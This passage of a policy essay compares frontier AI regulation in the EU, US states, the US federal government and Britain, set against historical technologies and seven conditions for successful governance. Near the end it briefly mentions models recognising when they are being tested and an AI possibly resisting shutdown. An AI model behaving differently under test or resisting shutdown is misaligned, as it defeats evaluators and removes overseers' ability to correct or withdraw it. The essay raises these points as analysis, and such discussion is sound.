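Amodei thinks the evidence has now arrived, mainly from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found significant improvement on multi-step simulated cyberattacks. So he proposes a second stage modelled on the FAA. Outside testers would examine every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He would support even stricter measures if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

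The first stage is easy to correct, as Collingridge advised. The plan's weakness is that the second stage must follow soon after the evidence, and Amodei himself thinks policy is at least a year behind. The FAA also had decades of accidents to learn from. Sayash Kapoor, quoted in the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, says there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act. A tester who checks only that an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made while booking.

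Amodei also runs one of the companies best able to afford such rules. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is suspicious of AI companies that lobby for regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", according to Mondaq. Compliance has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, but a newcomer would lose the exemption just as it began to threaten the leaders. This is a better reason to watch how the rules are drafted than to have none, since early airlines also wanted regulation for commercial reasons and it made their passengers safer.

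### The European Union

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal sorted AI by use, banning a few uses, putting heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and leaving most others alone. This scheme had no obvious place for a general-purpose model that could screen applicants, write poems and explain chemistry. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the EU "scrambled" to rework the Act in 2023. France, Germany and Italy wanted only codes of conduct for general-purpose models, but the final text included binding duties. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, they must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents.

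The Act states these duties in general terms, and a code of practice fills in the details. Independent experts finished the code in July 2025, about two months late and three weeks before the duties began. Signing is voluntary but gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. Experts can revise a code much faster than a parliament can amend a law, so this is a sensible way to govern a technology that is still being developed.

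The EU has delayed its high-risk rules. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but companies still lacked technical standards explaining how to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Developers of standalone high-risk systems now have until December 2027, and those who build AI into regulated products have until August 2028. The amendments also added two banned uses and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The duties on general-purpose models did not change, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

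Postponing a rule that nobody yet knows how to follow is reasonable. But legislators took eight months to change the dates, whereas NIH revised its DNA guidelines about every three months in its busiest years.

### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed broadly similar laws. Each requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state.

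| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Distinctive rules | Protection for whistleblowers | Incident reports within 72 hours; a new state oversight office | Yearly outside audits; anonymous reporting inside the company |
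| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |

The main advance in Illinois's law is its audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other states requires audits, and that Illinois sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. But NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the auditors will check whether companies comply with the standards they set for themselves. A company can therefore make its audit easier to pass by setting weaker standards.

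A related problem is that a company that writes its own standard has a strong claim to know what the standard means. In an early dispute over California's SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework.

Illinois's penalties are small compared with the EU's. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum fine in Illinois at $3 million, for a repeat violation. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. That would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion, or 500 times the Illinois maximum.

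Thresholds based on computing also go out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. If efficiency triples every year, then after two years

computing needed = 10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

A developer could then use a ninth of the computing to match a model that had once been just over California's threshold. Legislators will therefore have to keep lowering the threshold.

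Even so, the three states may influence company practice across the country. Lawmakers estimate that these states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), and a company is unlikely to write separate safety plans for different states.

### Federal review without published rules

The federal government moved faster than the states, but largely in secret. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the National Security Agency to use a classified test to decide which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other partners. An earlier draft allowed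 90 days. Lawfare reports that the White House called off the signing of that draft hours before the ceremony, after calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Critics objected most loudly that review would slow American companies in the race with China, but also that voluntary review could become a licensing requirement.

The order says that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the public lost access to Fable. The department lifted the controls on 30 June (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). Meanwhile, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a wider release on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing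 System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the programme is now voluntary "in name only". The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reaches the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework does not clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk, and it excludes open models, which anyone can download and modify. Excluding them is odd because, unlike closed models, they cannot be withdrawn after release.

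There are good reasons to keep a test of hacking ability secret but fewer to keep the procedure secret, and a secret procedure makes it hard to tell whether officials treat companies equally. The government had been fighting Anthropic since February over the company's limits on military use of its models, and a court permanently blocked one of the government's measures on constitutional and procedural grounds. The Center for American Progress accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been justified. Outsiders can't check whether they were, whereas NIH published its proposed changes and debated them in public.

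Trump then chose a lighter approach. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House, promising internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and board reviews. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

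The government has little capacity to check the results itself. The Associated Press reports that the testing centre in the Commerce Department gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its findings.

### The bills in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing and let the government block dangerous models.

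| Bill | Who tests | How strict it is |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for unintended harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

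The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's second stage and in some ways goes beyond it. It would apply before a company uses a model internally, which matters if the danger comes from AI that helps to build its successors. It is also the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, which means July 2028 even if Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027.

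In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a more drastic plan to ban superintelligence permanently, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

In June, the bipartisan draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have imposed a three-year override of state laws on how companies develop models. Six months later, none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. This leaves states free to correct a weak federal law, but it also leaves companies with several sets of rules, which will remain their best argument for a single national standard.

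### Britain's voluntary testing

Britain has no law on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute has the staff and money to test models thoroughly, but companies choose whether to let it. For a long time they allowed it, and the institute tested both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the UK's AI safety testing institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time it had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays a report that the White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their next models from the institute until American officials had tested them. The White House reversed its policy after lobbying by a British minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access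 to new AI models for safety tests*.

A parliamentary committee wants to give the institute a basis in law, and Mondaq reports that OpenAI wants the institute to play a central role in any new regime. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not stop the US government from forbidding an American company to share one. A company might also respond by launching late in Britain or not at all. Britain has the expertise to test models but lacks authority over the American companies that develop them, and the United States is in nearly the opposite position.

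### How far the rules lag behind

The table gives the time from each rule's proposal to the date its main duties take effect. It also compares that date with the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026, which persuaded many policymakers that the risks were real. For comparison, the table includes China's rules for generative AI, which require providers to assess the security of public chatbots and control the chatbots' output.

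| Rule | Proposed, and AI at the time | Adopted | Main duties start | Proposal to start | Start compared with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | April 2021: models barely able to write code | June 2024 | August 2025 | 51 months | 8 months before |
| EU, standalone high-risk uses | April 2021: the same | June 2024 | December 2027 | 79 months | 20 months after |
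| China, generative AI | April 2023: GPT-4, a month old | July 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months | 32 months before |
| California | January 2025: first models trained to reason step by step | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | 3 months before |
| New York | March 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic judged just short of its biological-weapons threshold | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | 9 months after |
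| Illinois, audits | Early 2026: models writing much of AI companies' code | July 2026 | January 2028 | About 2 years | 21 months after |
| US executive order | May 2026: Mythos Preview | June 2026 | August 2026 | 2–3 months | 4 months after |

The EU took 51 months to get from its first proposal to duties on general-purpose AI models. In about the same time, according to Amodei, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The 51-month figure slightly overstates the EU's delay, because the first proposal hardly mentioned general-purpose models. EU governments first agreed on a text covering them in December 2022, 32 months before the duties began.

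California's 12 months is much shorter, but it leaves out most of 2024, which the state spent on SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed. The total is 23 months if counted from that bill's introduction in February 2024.

Executive authorities in Beijing and Washington made the fastest rules, without needing a legislature. China's rules mainly covered what chatbots may say, so they show that a government can act within months on something it already wants to control. They are weaker evidence that it could act as quickly on a danger it does not yet understand.

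Two of these sets of Western rules were in force when Mythos Preview appeared, but neither let a regulator block it at the time, and Anthropic itself decided to hold it back. California's law contains no power to block a model, and the European Commission could not use its own until August 2026.

### Rivalry and the search for agreement

The calls in September 2026 for slower AI development needed government support. Two days after Amodei's essay, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". His FTC chairman suspected the same leaders of trying to keep out competitors. The two objections are unlikely to both be right, because rules that bankrupted the leading companies would do little to protect them.

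Much of the American case against slowing AI development concerns China. Amodei shares the concern, which is why he supports chip controls. He says a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If China's leaders agree, they have good reason to catch up and to resist a slowdown that would keep them behind. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan for the same reason. Chip controls may provide the time Amodei wants, but they also make a later agreement with China harder to reach.

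China also has export controls, and in 2020 it added some AI technologies to its catalogue of restricted exports. These controls limit where the technology goes but not how fast Chinese companies develop it. Trump and Xi have discussed AI and agreed that safeguards are necessary, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, though agreeing on which safeguards is harder.

Other governments have tried to fill the gap. Soon after Amodei's essay, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she would invite the leading AI companies to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down, according to Mondaq. She also plans to work with countries such as Canada and Britain on security and testing models. The invitation is not binding, but the Commission can also use its new powers under the AI Act.

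Britain hopes to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to draft common principles for frontier AI. The United States and China both belong to the group, so an agreement there could cover the main developers. But LBC notes that the plan could cause friction with Trump, who has said he would resist attempts to rein in the technology.

### Whether the rules are catching up

Proposals are arriving faster. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks. Three large states passed laws in just over nine months. Their content has also changed. In 2025 lawmakers were mostly asking companies to publish documents, and by December 2026 they were discussing whether the government should limit how fast AI improves.

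But a bill doesn't restrain anyone until it becomes law and its duties take effect. Eleven AI bills cleared a House committee in July, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the original package, called the process "frustratingly slow". Most of the strict measures in the table don't start until 2027 or 2028, yet Amodei warned in September 2026 of severe damage within 6 to 12 months.

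On balance, the rules are catching up with frontier AI on disclosure but falling behind on the power to check a model and stop it. The European Commission has that power in law but has only just begun to use it. The United States has used export controls as a substitute, without public criteria, and Britain can only ask developers to cooperate. A serious incident might speed up regulation, as Mythos did, but it might also lead to more improvised measures like those of June.

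Some of the lag would be easy to remove. Illinois will not require outside audits until January 2028, but the largest companies have told the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. If they keep that promise, the state could bring its deadline forward by a year at little extra cost to them.

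## What separated success from failure

Slowness is only part of the reason governments handled some of these technologies badly. Britain took six years to turn the Warnock Report into law, but the resulting licensing system still works. Congress passed Section 230 within a year of the court ruling that prompted it, but set no date for reviewing it. Seven conditions seem to explain most of the difference between the successes and the failures.

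| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear weapons | Civil aviation | American nuclear power | British embryo research | Social media | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm shows early and in small doses | Untested | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Disputed |
| Mistakes can be reversed | Partly | No | Mostly | No | Partly | Partly | Disputed |
| Developers depend on a control point | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, for now |
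| The regulator is competent and independent | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | No | No |
| Rules are built to be revised | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Rivalry is weak or manageable | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Institutions learn as fast as the technology changes | Yes | No | Mostly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Result | No known harm; research flourished | Few nuclear states, huge arsenals | Very safe and widely used | Very safe, but little built | Widely accepted, but slow for patients | Large benefits, late rules, disputed harm | Open |

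These ratings are rough judgements, and hindsight has probably made some of them too neat. No case meets every condition, though aviation comes close. The most revealing case is nuclear power. American reactors killed almost nobody, thanks partly to a strong licensing agency, yet utilities stopped ordering them. Visible harm, a control point, a capable regulator and weak rivalry mostly help to keep people safe. Revisable rules and fast learning also help a society keep a technology's benefits, because they let regulators drop precautions that are no longer worthwhile.

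### How the conditions work

Air crashes are sudden and public, so investigators could improve aircraft after each one. Leaded petrol harmed people slowly and stayed on sale for almost a century.

Who sees the harm first also matters. In their report on frontier AI for California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues use tobacco as a warning. In 1954 an American Cancer Society study found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The cigarette companies' own research confirmed the danger, but the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first compulsory warning on American packets, in 1966, was a single line saying that smoking may be hazardous.

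Some mistakes are easier to undo than others. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators grounded the fleet and Boeing changed the software. Nobody can undo He Jiankui's edits to the genes of three children. In Gans's model, whether people should try out a doubtful technology or hold back depends largely on how easily they can undo a mistake.

Plutonium is a good control point because inspectors can weigh it and lock it up. Encryption had no comparable control point, since anyone who understands a method can copy it. Vermeer recounts that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding research on codes. After that failed, it warned an engineers' institute that a symposium on the subject would break the rules on arms exports. The press accused the agency of harassing scientists, Congress held hearings, and the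 research continued.

A regulator needs its own source of facts as well as its own managers. Britain's HFEA has its own inspectors and a chair from outside the profession, whereas the FAA relied on Boeing for information about MCAS. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues finds the same weakness in energy policy. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. The report advises using an industry's expertise but having outsiders check its claims. It adds that AI companies may not share the motives of oil and tobacco firms, and that many have published safety frameworks.

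NIH could change a containment level after a notice, a meeting and a vote, but Section 230 has kept its core protections for thirty years. International rules can be just as hard to change. The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace CFCs with chemicals called HFCs, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to amend the protocol to cover HFCs, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020). The paper suggests designing agreements with expiry dates, regular renegotiation, or modules that members can add later.

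Rivalry is manageable when competitors gain from each other's safety, as airlines did. But the United States and the Soviet Union each expected to gain from the other's weakness, and sharing information about weapons looked like helping an enemy choose targets.

What matters is how fast governance moves relative to the technology. Parliament is slow, but it passed its 14-day limit on embryo research in 1990, 26 years before any researcher came close to it. By contrast, the first American jury verdict against a social media company over addictive design came twenty years after Facebook added its news feed in 2006. The lag has been even longer for the internet's security flaws. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 1976 article, published twelve years before the Morris worm, that documented 339 computer crimes with an average loss of $544,000. A court convicted the worm's author under a 1986 law,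 but that did nothing to fix the internet's design.

### Parson's six kinds of risk

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, asks whether people know enough about a technological risk and whether they can control it. He uses the answers to identify three kinds of risk that industrial democracies have managed well and three they have managed badly.

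| Kind of risk | Examples | Knowledge | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Managed well* | | | |
| New technology, familiar way of causing harm | Exhaust fumes, industrial waste | Good | Late, but usually catches up |
| Complex system with precaution built in | Civil aviation, nuclear power, electricity grids | Weak | Strong |
| Extreme risk from research itself | Recombinant DNA, altered flu viruses, particle colliders | Very weak | Very strong |
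| *Managed badly* | | | |
| Newly discovered way of causing harm | Smog, acid rain, damage to the ozone layer | Weak and disputed at first | Weak, because the industry already exists |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Smartphones, social media, engineering the climate | Weak | Weak, because the users are everywhere |
| Loosely defined technology | AI, nanotechnology, synthetic biology | Weak | Weak, because rules miss their target |

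A new technology is often easier to govern than a new way of causing harm. A factory may use a new process, but if it gives off sulphur dioxide, chemists already know where the gas goes and regulators know how to limit it. When scientists discovered that CFCs destroy ozone, they had to win an argument about the chemistry against an established industry with an interest in prolonging it.

Knowledge was very poor in the case of the colliders. A few physicists feared that collisions in new machines at Brookhaven, near New York, and at CERN, near Geneva, might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Nobody could test this safely. But only two enormous facilities could do the experiments, and both took years to build, so experts had time to assess the risk without a moratorium. They concluded that the work could go ahead.

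Parson's account, like the table, suggests that a control point is valuable. In two of his three successes, knowledge of the danger was weak but control was strong, so a society can apparently do well without understanding a danger if it can control the people who create it. In 2016 he also named social media as a hard case, years before Britain or Australia passed their laws.

The accounts differ over nuclear power, which Parson counts as a clear success because so few people died. That judgement is right about safety but leaves out the electricity that cancelled reactors would have produced. He also says little about rivalry, because he deals mainly with environmental, health and safety risks inside industrial democracies. His categories depend mostly on the nature of the risk rather than on things a government can choose, such as how independent to make a regulator or how often to review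 a law.

AI has also changed category to some extent since he wrote. A law about all AI would cover spam filters as well as models that can break into computer networks. Recent state laws instead apply to a few large developers, and California's and New York's also set a computing threshold. Frontier AI defined this way looks more like aviation or nuclear power, because a few technically skilled organisations run a few very large facilities. But AI lacks the decades of precaution that those industries had built into their equipment and routines. Hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules for those industries in principle, whereas strict rules for AI do meet such opposition.

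For the hard cases, Parson proposes imposing more controls before the evidence is good, provided that regulators can tighten, loosen or redirect them later. He would give technical agencies more of these decisions and admits that this takes some power away from elected bodies. The loss may not have to be large, since the members of the review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, knew nothing about recombinant DNA at the start and still reached a sensible decision.

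### Vermeer's four technologies

Vermeer, writing for the research organisation RAND, compares four technologies that people often propose as models for governing AI. The entries for genetic engineering describe it as it was at the time of the Asilomar conference.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious risk to security or safety | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
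| Both civil and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

He then describes three possible futures for AI. If it is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, something like the nuclear agencies could work. If the dangers are minor, governments could leave most of the rules to industry, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, he recommends shared norms among researchers, as in genetic engineering, and warns against repeating the fight over encryption.

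The first and third futures have arrived together. Training a leading model takes a lot of expensive hardware, but anyone can copy a model once its developer releases it. Controls on chips may therefore delay a dangerous ability without keeping it scarce.

Vermeer also stresses agreement about what the rules are for, which is not among the seven conditions. In 1979 the National Security Agency began talking openly with universities, and the two sides agreed on a limited review of research on codes. This worked for a while, but the agreement collapsed after banks, shops and hospitals came to need strong encryption and the government did not keep up the discussions. In 2024 Vermeer predicted that a moratorium on AI would fail without agreement on the risks, as a 2023 call for one had, but he thought a frightening incident might change this. The incidents of 2026 persuaded several company leaders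 to ask for a slower pace, but they have not yet agreed on one.

Agreement probably results partly from the other conditions. People find it easier to agree when the harm is visible and nobody expects a rival to gain from their restraint. But the history of encryption shows that agreement does not always last.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

A handful of case histories cannot show how often governance works, but there is a larger sample for treaties. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed research that measured treaties' effects in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched about 24,000 records, found 224 studies, and combined the results of the 82 that reported enough detail, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

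In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their members intended. They found no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping or security. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as fining a country or expelling it, was the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

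Some treaties may even have done harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to increases in child labour. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, suggests in *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

These findings have major limits. The sample covers about one in 4,700 of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist, and includes only those that somebody chose to study. The review left out agreements between just two countries, which excludes most of the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. When a treaty prevents a rare disaster, there is also very little to measure. Countries choose which treaties to join, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. *Treaties and Human Rights* (Chilton and Posner, 2018) argues that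 even the studies that found improvements after ratification may have picked up long-term trends.

Still, the result on enforcement fits the nuclear cases, where pressure from powerful states accounted for much of the success. It is a reason to expect little from an international AI agreement under which governments only share information. It applies less to national disclosure laws, because a national government can act on what it learns.

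The review also found that smaller negotiations produced better results. In an example from Cihon and colleagues, 19 countries took eight months in 1947 to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. The talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a cut of 38%, though they also covered many more subjects. Since a few countries contain nearly all the frontier AI developers, a small agreement could cover most of the field. But Cihon and colleagues expect those countries to be the most reluctant to accept limits.

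### How often the alarm is false

Critics of early regulation often say that it mostly protects people from dangers that turn out not to exist. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a study for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner checked 88 cases that critics had cited as examples. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the activity did not pose that risk. This definition comes from *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

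Only four of the 88 cases were genuine false alarms, all of them American: a vaccination campaign against swine flu, a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, a long reluctance to allow irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. In the rest, governments had never acted, critics had considered only one of several dangers, or the remedy had risks of its own.

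The swine flu campaign was the most harmful. After an outbreak among twelve soldiers in 1976, President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the campaign after some 40 million people had been vaccinated. About one in 100,000 to 200,000 of them developed a rare nerve disease, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. One adviser had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until the danger was clearer. A stockpile would have been much easier to correct than a mass vaccination, but other officials feared that distribution would take too long if the epidemic came.

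Four out of 88 is a low figure for a list compiled from critics' own examples, but the definition of a false alarm is strict. It excludes suspected dangers that scientists can never quite rule out. It also excludes extremely expensive rules against small but real dangers, so costly reactor rules would not count. NIH's strict 1976 rules for the bacterium K-12 are not among the four either, though they look rather like a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner provide good evidence that regulators seldom act against dangers that do not exist, but much weaker evidence that they seldom overreact to real ones.

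### Famous cases, hindsight and luck

People remember the cases in the table because they were dramatic. Many other technologies came into use with modest rules and little trouble, but few people write about them as lessons for AI. Researchers also pick cases for their relevance to current arguments. Vermeer chose his four partly because influential people were already proposing them as models. Bommasani and colleagues concentrate on moments when a different rule could have changed the outcome. That focus makes causes easier to trace, but it selects for missed opportunities.

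There are also too few cases to test the seven conditions properly. Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in

2⁷ = 128 ways

and the table has only six cases besides AI. Somebody could probably write a different list that fitted them just as well.

A good outcome may also mean that the danger was never there, as with recombinant DNA, or that people were lucky, as they were with nuclear weapons in 1962. Parson admits this about his own successes. He says that where knowledge is poor enough, a risk assessment may be little more than a ritual, and the decision to proceed a gamble that happened to pay off. Scientists went ahead with both recombinant DNA and the colliders, and no catastrophe followed. But if each had carried a 77% chance of catastrophe, the chance of two good outcomes would have been

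(1 − 0.77)² ≈ 5.3%

By the usual 5% statistical standard, the record alone cannot rule out a risk that high. Biology and physics gave much better grounds for confidence.

Comparisons within one industry are more reliable because fewer things differ. Two airline crews made the same mistake near Dulles Airport six weeks apart, and operators at two similar reactors misread the same kind of failure eighteen months apart. In each pair, the first crew survived or recovered, but the second did not hear about it in time. This is fairly strong evidence that sharing reports of near misses prevents accidents. The evidence about rivalry is weaker because it rests on comparing airlines with superpowers, which differ in almost every other way too.

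### Frontier AI against the seven conditions

Advanced chips provide a control point for now, because leading models need them and few companies can make them. That control weakens as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, and it no longer applies to any model its developer has released for download.

Three conditions for success are missing in AI. The leading American companies are seldom more than a few months ahead of one another, and the United States and China each fear falling behind the other. No regulator is both competent and able to act. Britain's institute has the skills but no power to compel companies, and the European Commission has barely begun to use its powers. Institutions are also learning too slowly. The EU took more than four years to get from its first proposal to its first duties on general-purpose models, and AI changed enormously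 in that time.

Some rules for AI can change quickly. Experts can update the EU's code of practice without a new law, and companies can rewrite their frameworks in weeks. But this speed is useful only if the rules can become stricter as well as looser, and the most important revision so far, Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, made its rules looser.

The main dispute is about whether AI's harms will show early. In 2026, models under test broke into websites. These incidents look like useful warnings because they did no serious damage. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that such failures may reveal little about how a more powerful AI would behave. This worry is harder to dismiss because some models can recognise when they are being tested.

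People also disagree about whether mistakes with AI can be reversed. In June 2026 the public lost access to Fable 5 and got it back within three weeks, so a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded or that a foreign government has stolen. If an AI could resist being shut down, even its developer might be unable to withdraw it.

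One failed condition can undo several successes, so counting the conditions is a poor way to judge AI's prospects. Uranium and plutonium were excellent control points, but rivalry kept anyone from using them to restrain the superpowers. Rivalry may also undermine controls on chips, and it is probably the hardest of the failed conditions to change. The regulator's competence is the easiest to change, since the American testing centre has about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and Congress could close the gap for roughly $70 million a year.
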